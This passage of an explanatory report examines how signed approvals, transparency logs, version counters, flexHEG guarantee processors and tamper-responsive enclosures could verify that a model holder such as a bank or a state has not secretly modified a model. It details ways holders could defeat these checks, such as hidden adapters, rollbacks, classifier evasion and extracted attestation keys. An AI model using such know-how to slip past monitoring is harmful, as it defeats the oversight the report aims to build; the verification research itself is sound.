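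The parties can replace such a rule with narrower ones, such as a ban on training on biological sequences or a requirement to filter every answer. A machine can check that a filter has run. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run a public filter and a private AI agent together in a TEE, which signs each answer. This increases delay by 34% on average. They warn against presenting this as proof of safety, because the filter makes mistakes and a dishonest developer can study its code to find ways around it.

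Where the narrower rules still leave doubt, the parties can ask people to decide. A machine can check that three experts signed an approval for a modification, but not whether they were right to approve it.

### What the approvers sign

Counting signatures takes only a few lines of code. Petrie and Aarne give an example for updates to a chip's firmware, and the same procedure works for models. The program hashes the proposal and goes through the signatures one by one. It skips signatures from anyone not on the approved list and repeat signatures from the same signer, checks the rest, and accepts the proposal once enough are valid.

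If a modification needs signatures from three of five approvers, three dishonest approvers can push it through, as can a thief who has stolen three keys. Three approvers can also block it by refusing to sign. If the modification needs four signatures, pushing it through takes four approvers or stolen keys, but only two refusals are needed to block it. The bank and the developer might require two signatures for routine quantization and four for retraining.

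The signatures must cover every detail that the holder could otherwise change. "We approve the fine-tuning" would be useless.

| Item in the signed permission | What the bank could do without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the old model | Use the permission on another model |
| Operation, program and settings | Retrain the model when it has permission only to quantize it |
| Hash of the data, or of a certificate about the data | Train on other data |
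| Version of the rules | Claim that older, looser rules applied |
| Expiry date | Use the permission after the approvers have discovered a flaw |
| One-time number | Repeat the training until it gets a model it prefers |

The training program would check the permission before training starts and mark the one-time number as used. Nobody can sign the new model's hash at this point, because the model does not exist yet. The approvers would therefore sign twice, first to permit the training and again to permit the use of the new model, once they have its hash and test results.

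A signature proves that an approver agreed to an update, but it is harder to prove that someone did not sign. Petrie and Aarne point out that this would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds that person's key. If one government secretly approved a modification, its partner might never learn of it. The approved programs should therefore act only on permissions that appear in a shared record.

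### Manifests and public logs

Software companies already keep similar records. In *in-toto*, an open framework for software supply chains, the project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its input and output files. A verifier then compares these records with the plan.

The Open Source Security Foundation published a common format for signing models in June 2025. In this format, a *manifest* lists the hash of every file in a model, such as its weights, configuration and tokenizer, and one signature covers the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The bank therefore cannot combine the weights of one version with the tokenizer of another.

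The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has a certain property, such as a test score. Anyone who modifies the model adds a new signature, which extends its lineage. Each claim ends with "as attested by identity A", and the reader has to decide whether to trust A.

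That suits a company downloading a model from a well-known developer, but not a verifier who suspects A. OMS accepts any kind of key, including one the signer certified itself, so the bank could sign a false history in valid OMS format. The manifest becomes stronger evidence if an approved program creates the signing key inside a TEE and a quote covers the public key.

Sharif's proposal connects the claims in a chain of signed records covering the training data, the weights, any quantization, the deployment and each answer. Each record contains the hash of the one before. The quantization record also lists the rounding errors in each layer, so that a verifier can reject a model whose errors are suspiciously large. This would catch crude tampering, but an attacker could prepare the full-precision weights so that ordinary rounding makes the model malicious while keeping the errors within normal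 limits.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft by one person, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard. The March 2026 version was set to expire on 2 October 2026. It has no separate record for fine-tuning, and it requires a hardware quote only at deployment. The provider signs the rest with its own keys, and Sharif acknowledges that anyone who stole the provider's root key could forge the entire chain. For the bank, each record would have to come from an attested program, as in the PAL\*M quotes.

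The bank could still delete signed records it wants to hide and present a shorter chain. A *transparency log* guards against this by storing the hashes of all records in a Merkle tree and regularly publishing a signed copy of the top hash. With a million entries, 20 hashes are enough to prove that a record is in the log. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose false website certificates.

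A log contains only what someone has submitted. The serving program can enforce submission by loading a version only if it comes with a proof that the log includes it.

Nobody can reconstruct 8 billion weights from a published 256-bit hash, but a hash can still reveal something about the data behind it. Someone who suspects that a government trained a model on a particular public dataset can hash that dataset and look for a match. The holder can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing, and can later disclose the number to an inspector. Sharif's proposal puts training documents in their own Merkle tree, so that the holder can show an inspector one document without revealing the rest.

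A rival might also infer from a burst of log entries that a state is retraining its model during a crisis. The parties could limit access to the log, or each could submit one entry a day, whether or not it had anything to record.

### Old versions and divergent ones

The bank can roll back an update using only the old encrypted file, whose signatures remain valid. It could save the whole disk before updating from a flawed $M_1$ to a repaired $M_2$, then restore it afterwards, including any note of which version is the latest. Encryption does not prevent this because the old file is genuine.

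The usual defence is a *monotonic counter*, a number in protected hardware that software can raise but never lower. Petrie and Aarne describe the same idea for firmware, where a chip with rollback protection rejects any version whose number is lower than a value in secure memory. For models, each manifest would contain a version number. When $M_2$ goes into service, the counter rises to 2, and the serving program rejects $M_1$.

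The program should first save the encrypted $M_2$, then enter it in the log, and raise the counter last. If the counter rose before the bank had saved $M_2$, a power cut could erase the new version when the old one would no longer run, leaving the bank without a usable model.

Sometimes the holder has a good reason to return to an earlier version, for instance because $M_2$ gives customers wrong answers. Lowering the counter would defeat its purpose, so the approvers can instead sign a new version 3 with the same weights as version 1. The counter still only goes up, and anyone can see from the record that the return was deliberate.

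A counter on each machine does not prevent a fork. If the bank trained a different successor to $M_1$ on each of two servers and labelled both version 2, each server's counter would correctly read 2. To detect this, the servers need a shared log that accepts a new version only if its parent is the latest version in the log. Whichever model was submitted first would become version 2, and the log would reject the other. If the bank needed two models, say one for loans and one for fraud, the approvers could authorize two named branches, each with its own latest version.

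The bank controls the network, so it could also try to hide the update from a server by answering its requests with last month's copy of the log, in which $M_1$ was still the latest version. The server therefore sends the log a fresh nonce and accepts only a signed reply that contains it. The developer likewise sends the server a nonce and asks for a quote with the hash of the loaded model and the log's top hash, then compares both hashes with the latest entries. The published Attestable Audits protocols leave out protection against replayed messages, so a real system would have to add it.

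The log's operator could help the bank by showing it one history and the developer another. The developer, the regulator and other users can expose this by comparing the signed top hashes they received. Two different top hashes for logs of the same length prove that the operator cheated. The two governments would each want to keep a full copy of the log, and they could require both operators' signatures on every entry.

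A state that keeps its machines off the internet can still take part. Log updates can enter through a *data diode*, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. The state has to report only each new version's hash and a short signed record. The hash has 64 characters, so an official could copy it out by hand.

### Changing the rules

Any fixed set of rules will become outdated as new attacks and training methods appear, so the rules must be changeable. But anyone who can change the rules can also abolish them. If three of five approvers could change who the approvers are, they could remove the other two and later approve anything they liked. Changes to the list of approvers, or to the number of signatures required, therefore need more signatures than an ordinary modification.

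The flexHEG proposal contains the most detailed process for updating the rules. It describes a separate *guarantee processor* that checks an accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne would let this processor accept new rules only if enough named parties sign them. A small change to a number within an agreed range might need a simple majority, and a change to the whole system a larger majority. An update can also change how the processor accepts later updates.

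The holder might not install stricter rules. If the chips only report what they have done, this does little harm, because each report records which rules applied. If the chips are supposed to block forbidden work, they need a way to force the update. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should need a regularly renewed licence that sets the lowest permitted version of the rules. An accelerator without a current licence, or with rules older than the licence allows, would stop working. With three-month licences, a holder could ignore new rules for up to three months.

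*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an arrangement for a treaty. All approvers must sign a new set of rules, which expires after, for example, three months. If they cannot agree on a successor, a majority can extend the existing rules, so no single approver can shut the system down by refusing to sign.

With only two governments, a majority would still require both of them, so they would need a neutral third approver. Either government could then block new rules, and the other could keep the old ones in force with the neutral party's help. This favours the existing rules, which is reassuring unless they turn out to have a dangerous gap. Davidad wants chips to be able to receive new rules about every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an emergency. But if every update needs all the signatures, the governments would have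 to agree that quickly.

Davidad also wants updates that permanently limit later ones, so that the approvers could, for example, promise never to use the chips for covert surveillance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that key parts of this original vision are probably infeasible in the first versions, for technical and political reasons. Petrie and Aarne consider a related promise, a minimum set of rules under which a chip could always keep running, perhaps at reduced speed. A government would be more willing to install chips that its rivals could never switch off completely. But if someone later found a security flaw in those permanent rules, the approvers could fix it only with the cooperation of the chip's holder, who might be exploiting it.

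## Chips built to check and enforce rules

A key service can protect only weights that are still encrypted. Suppose the bank gets a readable copy of $M_0$ from a former employee of the developer. The bank can switch off confidential mode, load the copy on the same GPU and train it on anything it likes. The service would have no record of this training because the bank never requests a key. A governed chip would apply the rules to all work on the accelerator, including work on unencrypted models.

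FlexHEG is the most detailed proposal for such a chip. The technical study by Petrie and Aarne, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, describes adding a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an accelerator. The processor checks the accelerator's work against the rules, and the enclosure protects both from physical tampering.

### A small processor beside a large one

The guarantee processor sits next to the accelerator, checks its work, and signs a certificate when the work meets the rules. The bank could send the developer this certificate and keep the loan letters in the building. If the work breaks a rule, the processor could also stop the accelerator.

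A separate processor is easier to trust than a whole GPU, whose design is a trade secret. The processor's makers could publish its design, and each government could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using guarantee processors from three manufacturers, running the same checks on all of them and acting on the majority result. Ideally, the processor would be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU, about 0.5% of the GPU's total.

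The processor also needs reliable information about the accelerator. Power use is hard to fake but reveals little about which model is running. The accelerator's memory contains the weights, and a device in an ordinary expansion slot can be set up to read it, but the data passes through several other components on the way, and a skilled attacker might substitute false data. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their study in April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocked such reads by other companies' devices, so the bank would have had to choose between confidential mode and a plug-in processor that inspects memory.

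### Controlling the way in and out

To deal with false data, Petrie and Aarne propose an *interlock*, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. The guarantee processor can read, block or encrypt whatever passes through the interlock. This lets it treat the accelerator as a black box, without trusting what happens inside.

The closer the interlock is to the computing circuits, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne made rough estimates for an H100.

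| Traffic through the interlock | Data per second | Computing power needed to encrypt it, as a share of the H100's |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |
| Between GPUs over NVLink | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| Between the GPU and the rest of the server | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |

They consider the *network interface controller*, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, the most promising part for outsiders to modify. Fast controllers already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and they can be replaced. Amazon, for example, fits its own controllers in NVIDIA's racks.

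Guarantee processors in these controllers could also control which accelerators may work together. The operator would declare the planned connections before a job starts. Each processor would share its encryption key only with the approved machines, so an undeclared accelerator could not read the traffic.

The network controller is a good place to monitor a training run that spans a data centre, but probably a poor place to catch a small modification. In NVIDIA's NVL72 system, 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink without using the controllers, and saved weights arrive over a separate network. PAL\*M fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a single GPU, and a job like that might send nothing through the controller. To catch it, the controller would have to read the GPU's memory directly, which risks returning false data, or the parties would have to put interlocks on the network that carries saved weights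 as well.

### Logging for a later audit

Petrie and Aarne describe four ways of checking the work, mostly with large training runs in mind. They do not work through a small modification, such as fine-tuning or an adapter, so readers can only infer how well each method would work on one.

The simplest method is to keep records for an auditor. The guarantee processor takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments and stores their hashes in protected hardware. At the audit, the holder produces the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the memory changed from one to the next. The holder could keep the records on its premises and hand them over only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or release them after a delay that protects its trade secrets.

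Memory snapshots could work well for checking whether a model has been modified. A snapshot includes the weights and any loaded adapter, so an auditor could check them against the approved hashes. If the weights differ between two snapshots, something other than ordinary inference has happened.

Snapshots can miss a short fine-tuning run. If the processor takes an average of one an hour, it has only about an 8% chance of taking one during a five-minute run. At one a minute, the chance exceeds 99%, but the holder would have to keep 115 terabytes of snapshots a day for each GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, unless it could recreate them by repeating the work. Later snapshots would still reveal the altered model if the bank used it on a governed chip. The auditor would also see any loan letters in memory, so this method is better suited to two governments with a public dataset than to the bank.

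### Scanning for suspicious patterns

Automated scanning demands less of the holder. The guarantee processor records power use, clock cycles, memory patterns and traffic between accelerators, and a classifier checks whether they resemble permitted work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, cites classifiers that distinguished AI training from other computing jobs with 95% accuracy. Nobody had systematically tested them on jobs disguised to avoid detection.

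Even a classifier that is right 95% of the time about both forbidden and permitted jobs would produce many false alarms. If the bank runs 10,000 jobs and ten are forbidden, the classifier will flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 500 permitted ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a wrongly accused developer could produce a harmless job that sets off the same alarm, instead of revealing the real job.

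A chip holder that doesn't mind being caught can keep altering a forbidden job until the classifier passes it. Trying to stay hidden is riskier, because the regulator could later run a newer classifier on the old logs. But hiding from the classifier is difficult only while its workings remain secret, and governments may insist on inspecting them before they accept the chips.

Scanning could probably distinguish a long fine-tuning run from inference, since fine-tuning also works backwards through the network to calculate corrections. A run on ten examples would leave little time for a pattern to appear. Adapters would be even harder to detect, because using one would barely change the model's power use or timing. None of these measurements could identify the base model.

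### Declaring every operation

A *compute graph* lists a job's operations and the blocks of data each one reads and writes. Under this method, the developer declares the graph and the guarantee processor checks that the accelerator followed it.

A *static* declaration describes the whole job in advance, so the processor can reject a forbidden job before it starts. Static declarations don't work for models whose operations depend on the data, such as mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. A *dynamic* declaration describes each operation as it happens. Petrie and Aarne recommend that ambitious research projects focus on dynamic declarations, which they expect to protect privacy better than manual audits and to be harder to fool than scanning.

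The processor can check a declaration by recomputing a random part of each result. Suppose the bank declares that it is multiplying an input by an approved matrix $W$, but uses $W + AB$ to include a hidden adapter. The adapter is small, but it changes almost all of the 4,096 numbers in the output. Recomputing 0.5% of them, or about 20, exposes the adapter if any differ by more than normal rounding error. The processor would need a trusted copy of $W$ to do this.

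An interlock could provide that copy by hashing the weights as they enter. The same model has different hashes when it is stored at another precision or divided among eight GPUs, so the approved list would need hashes for the pieces of every permitted version. A list of forbidden models would be useless, because changing one digit of the weights would produce a hash that wasn't on it. The chip would therefore have to refuse all unlisted weights. That may be acceptable on machines reserved by treaty for one model, but it would be a serious restriction in a general-purpose data centre.

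Petrie and Aarne list detecting gradient descent, the usual training method, as a check that researchers still have to develop. For modification, it might be simpler to forbid any unauthorized write to the memory that holds the weights, which would also cover merging and direct editing. The bank might still try to declare an adapter as ordinary input data, so the rules would have to limit what the program can do with its inputs.

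Rechecking declared results also does not reveal undeclared operations. To detect them, the processor would have to monitor every instruction or confirm that memory changes only as the graph specifies. Petrie and Aarne leave the timing of such checks to future research.

The graph could also become very large. Petrie and Aarne assume that an accelerator performs about ten operations per second and that each operation takes a kilobyte to describe. With 100,000 accelerators on one job, the full graph would grow by a gigabyte every second, too fast for each processor to keep a copy.

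The figure of ten looks much too low for language models. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. If software combines the matrix multiplications in each layer into four operations, a GPU that generates 100 tokens a second for one user performs 12,800 of these operations a second. Their records would repeat and compress well, but the processor would have to check them at that rate.

### Restricting the programming tools

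The remaining method lets the holder use the accelerator only through an approved framework, whose limited set of commands makes forbidden work impossible to request. Petrie and Aarne suggest building the framework from existing tools such as PyTorch, which many developers use to write their models, although PyTorch was not designed to resist a hostile user.

The commands would have to be fairly coarse to control modification. A framework with commands for multiplying and adding matrices provides most of what a programmer needs to write a fine-tuning program, while one that offers only "load an approved model" and "generate an answer" does not. A third command could start fine-tuning if the approvers had signed a permission. The framework could check the hashes of the base model and any adapter before loading them.

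This is much like the key service's list of approved programs, except that it covers every job on the chip. It would suit the bank, which wants to do a few standard things. A research laboratory would have to wait for someone to add a command before it could try a new training method.

### Counting operations across many accelerators

Petrie and Aarne give a worked example of a rule that limits the total computation behind a model. After a power cycle clears the accelerator's memory, each interlock starts with a new identity and a count of zero. It then keeps a log with a separate count for every accelerator that could have influenced its data.

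When an accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches the whole log. The receiving interlock adds any new sources and, for each source $s$ already in its log, keeps the larger count:

$$c_s \leftarrow \max(c_s, c'_s).$$

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
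| A sends data to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends data to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The total is 3,000, which is correct. With a single running total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and counted its first operations twice. A log for a million accelerators takes up only about 30 megabytes.

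A dishonest holder could save a half-trained model, reset the counters and bring the file back disguised as new training data. The interlock therefore hashes all outside data and admits it only after an auditor vouches for it or a waiting period passes. If the cap is $10^{26}$ operations and the waiting period is three months, a run ten times that size would take more than two years.

A cap that large would not restrict the bank's fine-tuning, which needs roughly 80 million times fewer operations.

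The log's hashes may be more useful than its counts for checking how a model was modified. The interlock can export a signed certificate of the log with the finished data. If the base model, the adapter and the training data all entered from outside, the certificate would contain their hashes and so record the model's lineage, even if the model had never been under the key service's control. Petrie and Aarne designed the log to count operations, so this use is an inference.

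They would also let small amounts of unexplained data enter without an audit or a long delay. Ten hostile examples take up a few dozen kilobytes, no more than a handful of long customer questions. To prevent unauthorized changes to the model, the rules would have to stop even small amounts of such data from influencing the weights.

Simpler governed chips would only count computation, so they could not show which model the bank had changed. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 tiny security blocks, which together would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Each block would disable part of the chip when its allowance of computation ran out. Another proposal would reuse the performance counters already in the H100. Ansari considers this the weakest option because firmware can access the counters.

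### Four places to add the checks

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding flexHEG functions to accelerators.

| Route | What changes | Security | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | The chip or its circuit board | Potentially the strongest, because attackers have difficulty altering signals inside a chip | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development |
| Retrofitted hardware | An added device or a replacement network controller | An attacker can separate it from the accelerator more easily, so it depends heavily on the enclosure | 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward |
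| Firmware | Code on processors already in the accelerator | Limited to the protections the device already has, and harder for outsiders to audit | 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward |
| Software | Programs in a TEE on the server's CPU | Can produce evidence, but cannot stop the holder from running something else | Partly available now |

Each NVIDIA GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors, including one with access to the GPU's entire memory. Firmware on these processors could be a compromise, but the two governments would need the manufacturer's help to install their own, because devices that check signatures when they start accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

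The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, and the company Mithril Security have already used the software route to demonstrate leasing a confidential model to an untrusted customer. PAL\*M goes further by attesting modifications to a model.

For integrated hardware, Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years from when manufacturers begin work. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, using data from the research institute Epoch AI, for the new chips to make older ones useless for frontier development.

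Even 7.9 years is too optimistic for small modifications, because an H100 will still be useful for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model long after it stops being useful for training a frontier model. Gomes notes that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

### The 2027 goal

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies were planning enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030, and later AI development might use the same buildings and chips. They proposed a programme costing $10 million to $100 million to develop a tamper-evident enclosure, a guarantee processor, a reliable compute graph and automatic checks. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts.

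According to Ansari's survey, nobody had manufactured the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks by April 2026. Ansari classifies flexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. The survey covers only published work, and Ansari acknowledges that chip makers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

Partial prototypes exist, but neither of the two described here is a chip that could enforce a treaty. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, describes an effort to build a proof of concept from standard parts for under $5,000 a unit. It was not meant to meet all the report's security requirements. The 2025 study mentions another prototype, which measures power use in fine detail.

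Ansari gives 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment. These figures come from an earlier report by Aarne and colleagues, so their rough agreement with the flexHEG estimate does not independently confirm it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also relies on the flexHEG team for its estimate that the technology might take "several years".

If manufacturers started in October 2026, integrated chips would displace older ones between mid-2030 and late 2034, according to Petrie and Aarne's estimate. On Ansari's figures, deployment would be widespread between early 2032 and late 2034. Either way, the full design will almost certainly miss the 2027 goal. Some retrofitted logging could arrive sooner, but the first large data centres in the current wave of construction will mostly contain ordinary accelerators.

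Governments can require new features in chips because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Ansari's survey suggests this advantage could erode between about 2032 and 2036, which adds a further deadline. The dates are rough projections, but they leave little time to act.

Some of Ansari's ratings already need updating. The survey rates workload attestation on accelerators as immature, partly because confidential mode did not support several GPUs at once. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid reported tests of training on eight protected GPUs. That progress helps the software route more than flexHEG, which needs special hardware that still has to be built and tested against attacks.

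Funding is another obstacle. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, is asking for about $30 million for a three-year programme to build a mature prototype and test it in realistic conditions. IFP argues that no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to do the work unaided.

### Cost, false alarms and daily work

Data-centre owners will object to anything that makes expensive chips slower. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne put the acceptable increase in cost at 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with high-level support. Asad and Grunseid measured training slowdowns in confidential mode that exceed the two lower limits.

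Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce the delay. With AES-GCM, they can do much of the calculation before the data arrives, then combine the result with the data very quickly. But Ansari points out that nobody has published a figure for how much a guarantee processor would slow an accelerator by handling all its traffic.

False alarms become more disruptive in large clusters. Petrie and Aarne say only that false alarms should be rare. If a faulty check stopped each chip once every ten years, a training run on 16,000 chips would stop more than four times a day. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on about that many H100s, already had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or between eight and nine a day.

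The chip may be able to control modification without stopping the computation. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG could require exported weights to be encrypted. The guarantee processor could let a suspicious fine-tuning job finish and withhold the key to the new weights until someone had investigated. A false alarm would delay use of the new model but wouldn't interrupt the job. Withholding the key would be too late if the bank could use the altered model during the same job, so the rules would have to forbid that.

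Declaring every operation would also make programming slower and debugging harder. But Petrie and Aarne note that tools such as PyTorch already produce compute graphs, and they estimate that software to translate an accelerator's instructions into declarations automatically would take about four person-years to build. The bank would have little extra work because it runs the same fine-tuning program a few times a year, but a frontier laboratory that writes its own low-level code might have to update its declarations every week.

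Holders may also worry that a chip that inspects all their work will spy on them. The 2024 design would send nothing out without the owner's permission and review. The owner could compile the firmware from public source code and keep the machine off the internet. A government could check these promises more easily than a bank, because it has the laboratories to examine the chip.

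## What the hardware's signature rests on

The same laboratories could also try to extract the chip's signing key. Every quote from a TEE and every certificate from a governed chip depends on a private key inside hardware that a manufacturer made and the holder keeps in its own building. A holder that extracted the key could sign a false history. A manufacturer could do the same if it had kept a copy of the key or vouched for a key that belonged to no real chip.

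### The holder as a trusted party

A product's *threat model* states which attacks the product is meant to resist and whom its users have to trust. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's protected virtual machines, lists AMD, its firmware and whoever physically hosts the machine among the trusted parties. The host must "refrain from invasive physical attacks against the silicon". In a public cloud, the host is a large company with a reputation to lose. In the bank's case the host is the bank itself, and under the treaty it is the state that the other government wants to check. A verifier who relies on a commercial TEE therefore has to trust the holder not to attack the chip, even though the holder is the party being checked.

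In 2025, university researchers with physical access to servers defeated the memory protection of current Intel and AMD processors and extracted an Intel attestation key. Their equipment cost under $1,000, according to CyberInsider. Both companies replied that such attacks were outside their threat models. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reported using only software to recover the root secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors.

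According to SecurityWeek, the 2025 researchers say their work also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the protected virtual machine. If the bank could forge the virtual machine's quote, the verifier could no longer rely on that machine's check of the GPU.

Manufacturers respond differently to different physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about an earlier report. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says the company released updates in December 2025 for another weakness that requires physical access, although AMD considered that attack out of scope too. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's position on physical attacks unchanged. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a real fix for the 2025 findings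 requires changing the memory-encryption circuits inside the processor, so servers already in use will remain vulnerable.

After the researchers built an automated program that issued false quotes signed with a genuine Intel key, Intel updated its lists of revoked certificates. A verifier with an old copy of the list would still have accepted the forgeries. Revocation also requires someone to know about the theft, and a state that had extracted a key would use it secretly, unlike university researchers, who publish their results.

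The verifier can reduce the risk by accepting quotes only from processors that the parties have registered and installed under the agreement. If it accepted any genuine Intel processor, the state could extract a key from a server that no inspector had seen.

*TEE Anchor* points out that servers are safer in a well-guarded data centre, because an attacker has to reach the machine. It proposes having an organization vouch for such servers. That helps when the guard is independent of the holder. The bank could move its server to another company's building, but it bought the model so that customer records would stay in its own building. The two governments could both post guards at each data centre. Petrie and Aarne suggest that, while engineers develop better hardware, existing TEEs could serve a treaty, especially alongside tamper evidence, extra sensors and intelligence agencies that look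 for cheating.

The bank can afford the equipment, but its employees are an obstacle. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to confine this kind of cheating to a few trusted people, because anyone else might report it. They also cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped rig emissions tests, so the fear of whistleblowers doesn't always prevent a larger conspiracy. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to the work and treat it as a matter of national security.

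### Seals and self-destruction

A better enclosure can protect the key in two ways. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it. A *tamper-responsive* enclosure detects an attempt to open it and erases its keys or disables the device. Which one the parties need depends on whether the holder is making a claim about the past or a promise about the future.

Suppose a government reports in June that it has made no unapproved change since January. If inspectors find the seals intact, they have good reason to believe that the machine's records for those months came from unaltered hardware. Breaking a seal in July doesn't weaken that evidence if the inspectors already have the records. If they don't, someone who breaks the seal could steal the signing key and use it to sign false records for May. The government therefore has to hand over its records, or at least their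 hashes, before each inspection.

A seal alone can't guarantee that the chips will still block forbidden work next year, because a government that has decided to leave the treaty openly won't care that a broken seal exposes it. The chip has to stop working before anyone can remove the part that enforces the rules. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo that preceded the longer flexHEG studies, required that any technically viable attack that gets past the check leave the device permanently unusable.

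Tamper evidence is the easier of the two to build. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and round-the-clock cameras, and most data centres have cameras. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Using several kinds of seal on the same device would make it harder still.

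A tamper-responsive enclosure has to monitor itself constantly. One design embeds a fine conducting mesh in the walls and measures its electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through the mesh. Another sends radio waves around the inside and detects changes in their pattern, though tests of the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had used only metal probes. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages, radiation or laser light.

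What the enclosure does next depends on what it protects. Erasing the keys keeps encrypted weights secret and stops the machine from producing valid quotes. But a chip without keys could still train an unencrypted model. To prevent that, the device has to destroy the accelerator's ability to compute. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that would overload the chip and, more experimentally, a reactive material that would burn it. Designers could also build in *antifuses*, tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage, and make the chip depend on most of them staying open.

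The sensors need power even when the machine is unplugged, so the enclosure needs a battery. The 2024 memo also suggests a fail-safe in which losing power triggers the destruction. This would stop an attacker from waiting for the battery to run down, but a flat battery in a warehouse would destroy a working accelerator. The memo proposes supplying power during shipment, much as is done for refrigerated cargo.

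A *physically unclonable function*, or PUF, falls between the two kinds of enclosure. It derives a secret key from tiny irregularities in the hardware, such as the electrical properties of the mesh. Opening the enclosure changes the mesh, which destroys the key without a battery. But deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds. To disable the accelerator as well, the designers would have to encrypt something it can't run without, such as its firmware. An attacker with one leaked copy of that firmware could then revive every device they had opened.

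### Enclosing a hot, fast chip

Banks already use small tamper-responsive computers, called *hardware security modules*, to guard their cryptographic keys. Level 4 of the American standard FIPS 140 is its highest grade for physical protection. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found four devices at that level, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model. The makers publish little about their defences, so outsiders can't easily judge how long a device would resist a state's attack. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that they find hard to estimate.

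The bank and its developer could put the key service, the version counter and the log's signing key in such a module now, which would make the master key much harder to steal. But the module would not protect the model's own key or the weights once they reached the server that runs the model, so the enclosure would have to cover the accelerator too.

The first difficulty with enclosing the chip is heat. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. A wall between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the wall goes around the cooler as well, heat must still get out through it. Air cooling needs openings, which Petrie and Aarne would fill with metal foam so that nobody could see or reach straight through. With liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

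Data also has to cross the enclosure's wall at very high speed, and any data that leaves needs encryption. If the enclosure surrounds only one accelerator, all of that accelerator's NVLink traffic is exposed. Enclosing a whole rack keeps that traffic inside, but technicians then can't reach the chips without opening the enclosure.

Repairs would soon become a problem. If, for illustration, 3% of accelerators needed attention each year, the chance of having to open an enclosure within the year would be 3% with one accelerator, 22% with eight and 89% with 72. The builder could include spares and leave failed chips in place. Petrie and Aarne consider this easier in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where switches connect the chips, than in Google's systems, where each chip links to its neighbours and a failure disrupts the routes between them.

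A large enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. At the extreme, the enclosure is the whole data centre. But an attacker who gets inside can reach every accelerator at once, and a larger boundary has more places for a flaw. Several layers could combine the advantages of large and small enclosures, with a protected chip inside a sealed rack inside a guarded building.

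### What random inspection can catch

Inspectors can't open every device, so they would check a random sample, as AFTUNE's customer does with blocks of training. If they inspect $s$ of $n$ devices and the holder has altered $k$, the chance of finding at least one altered device is about

$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{s}{n}\right)^k.$$

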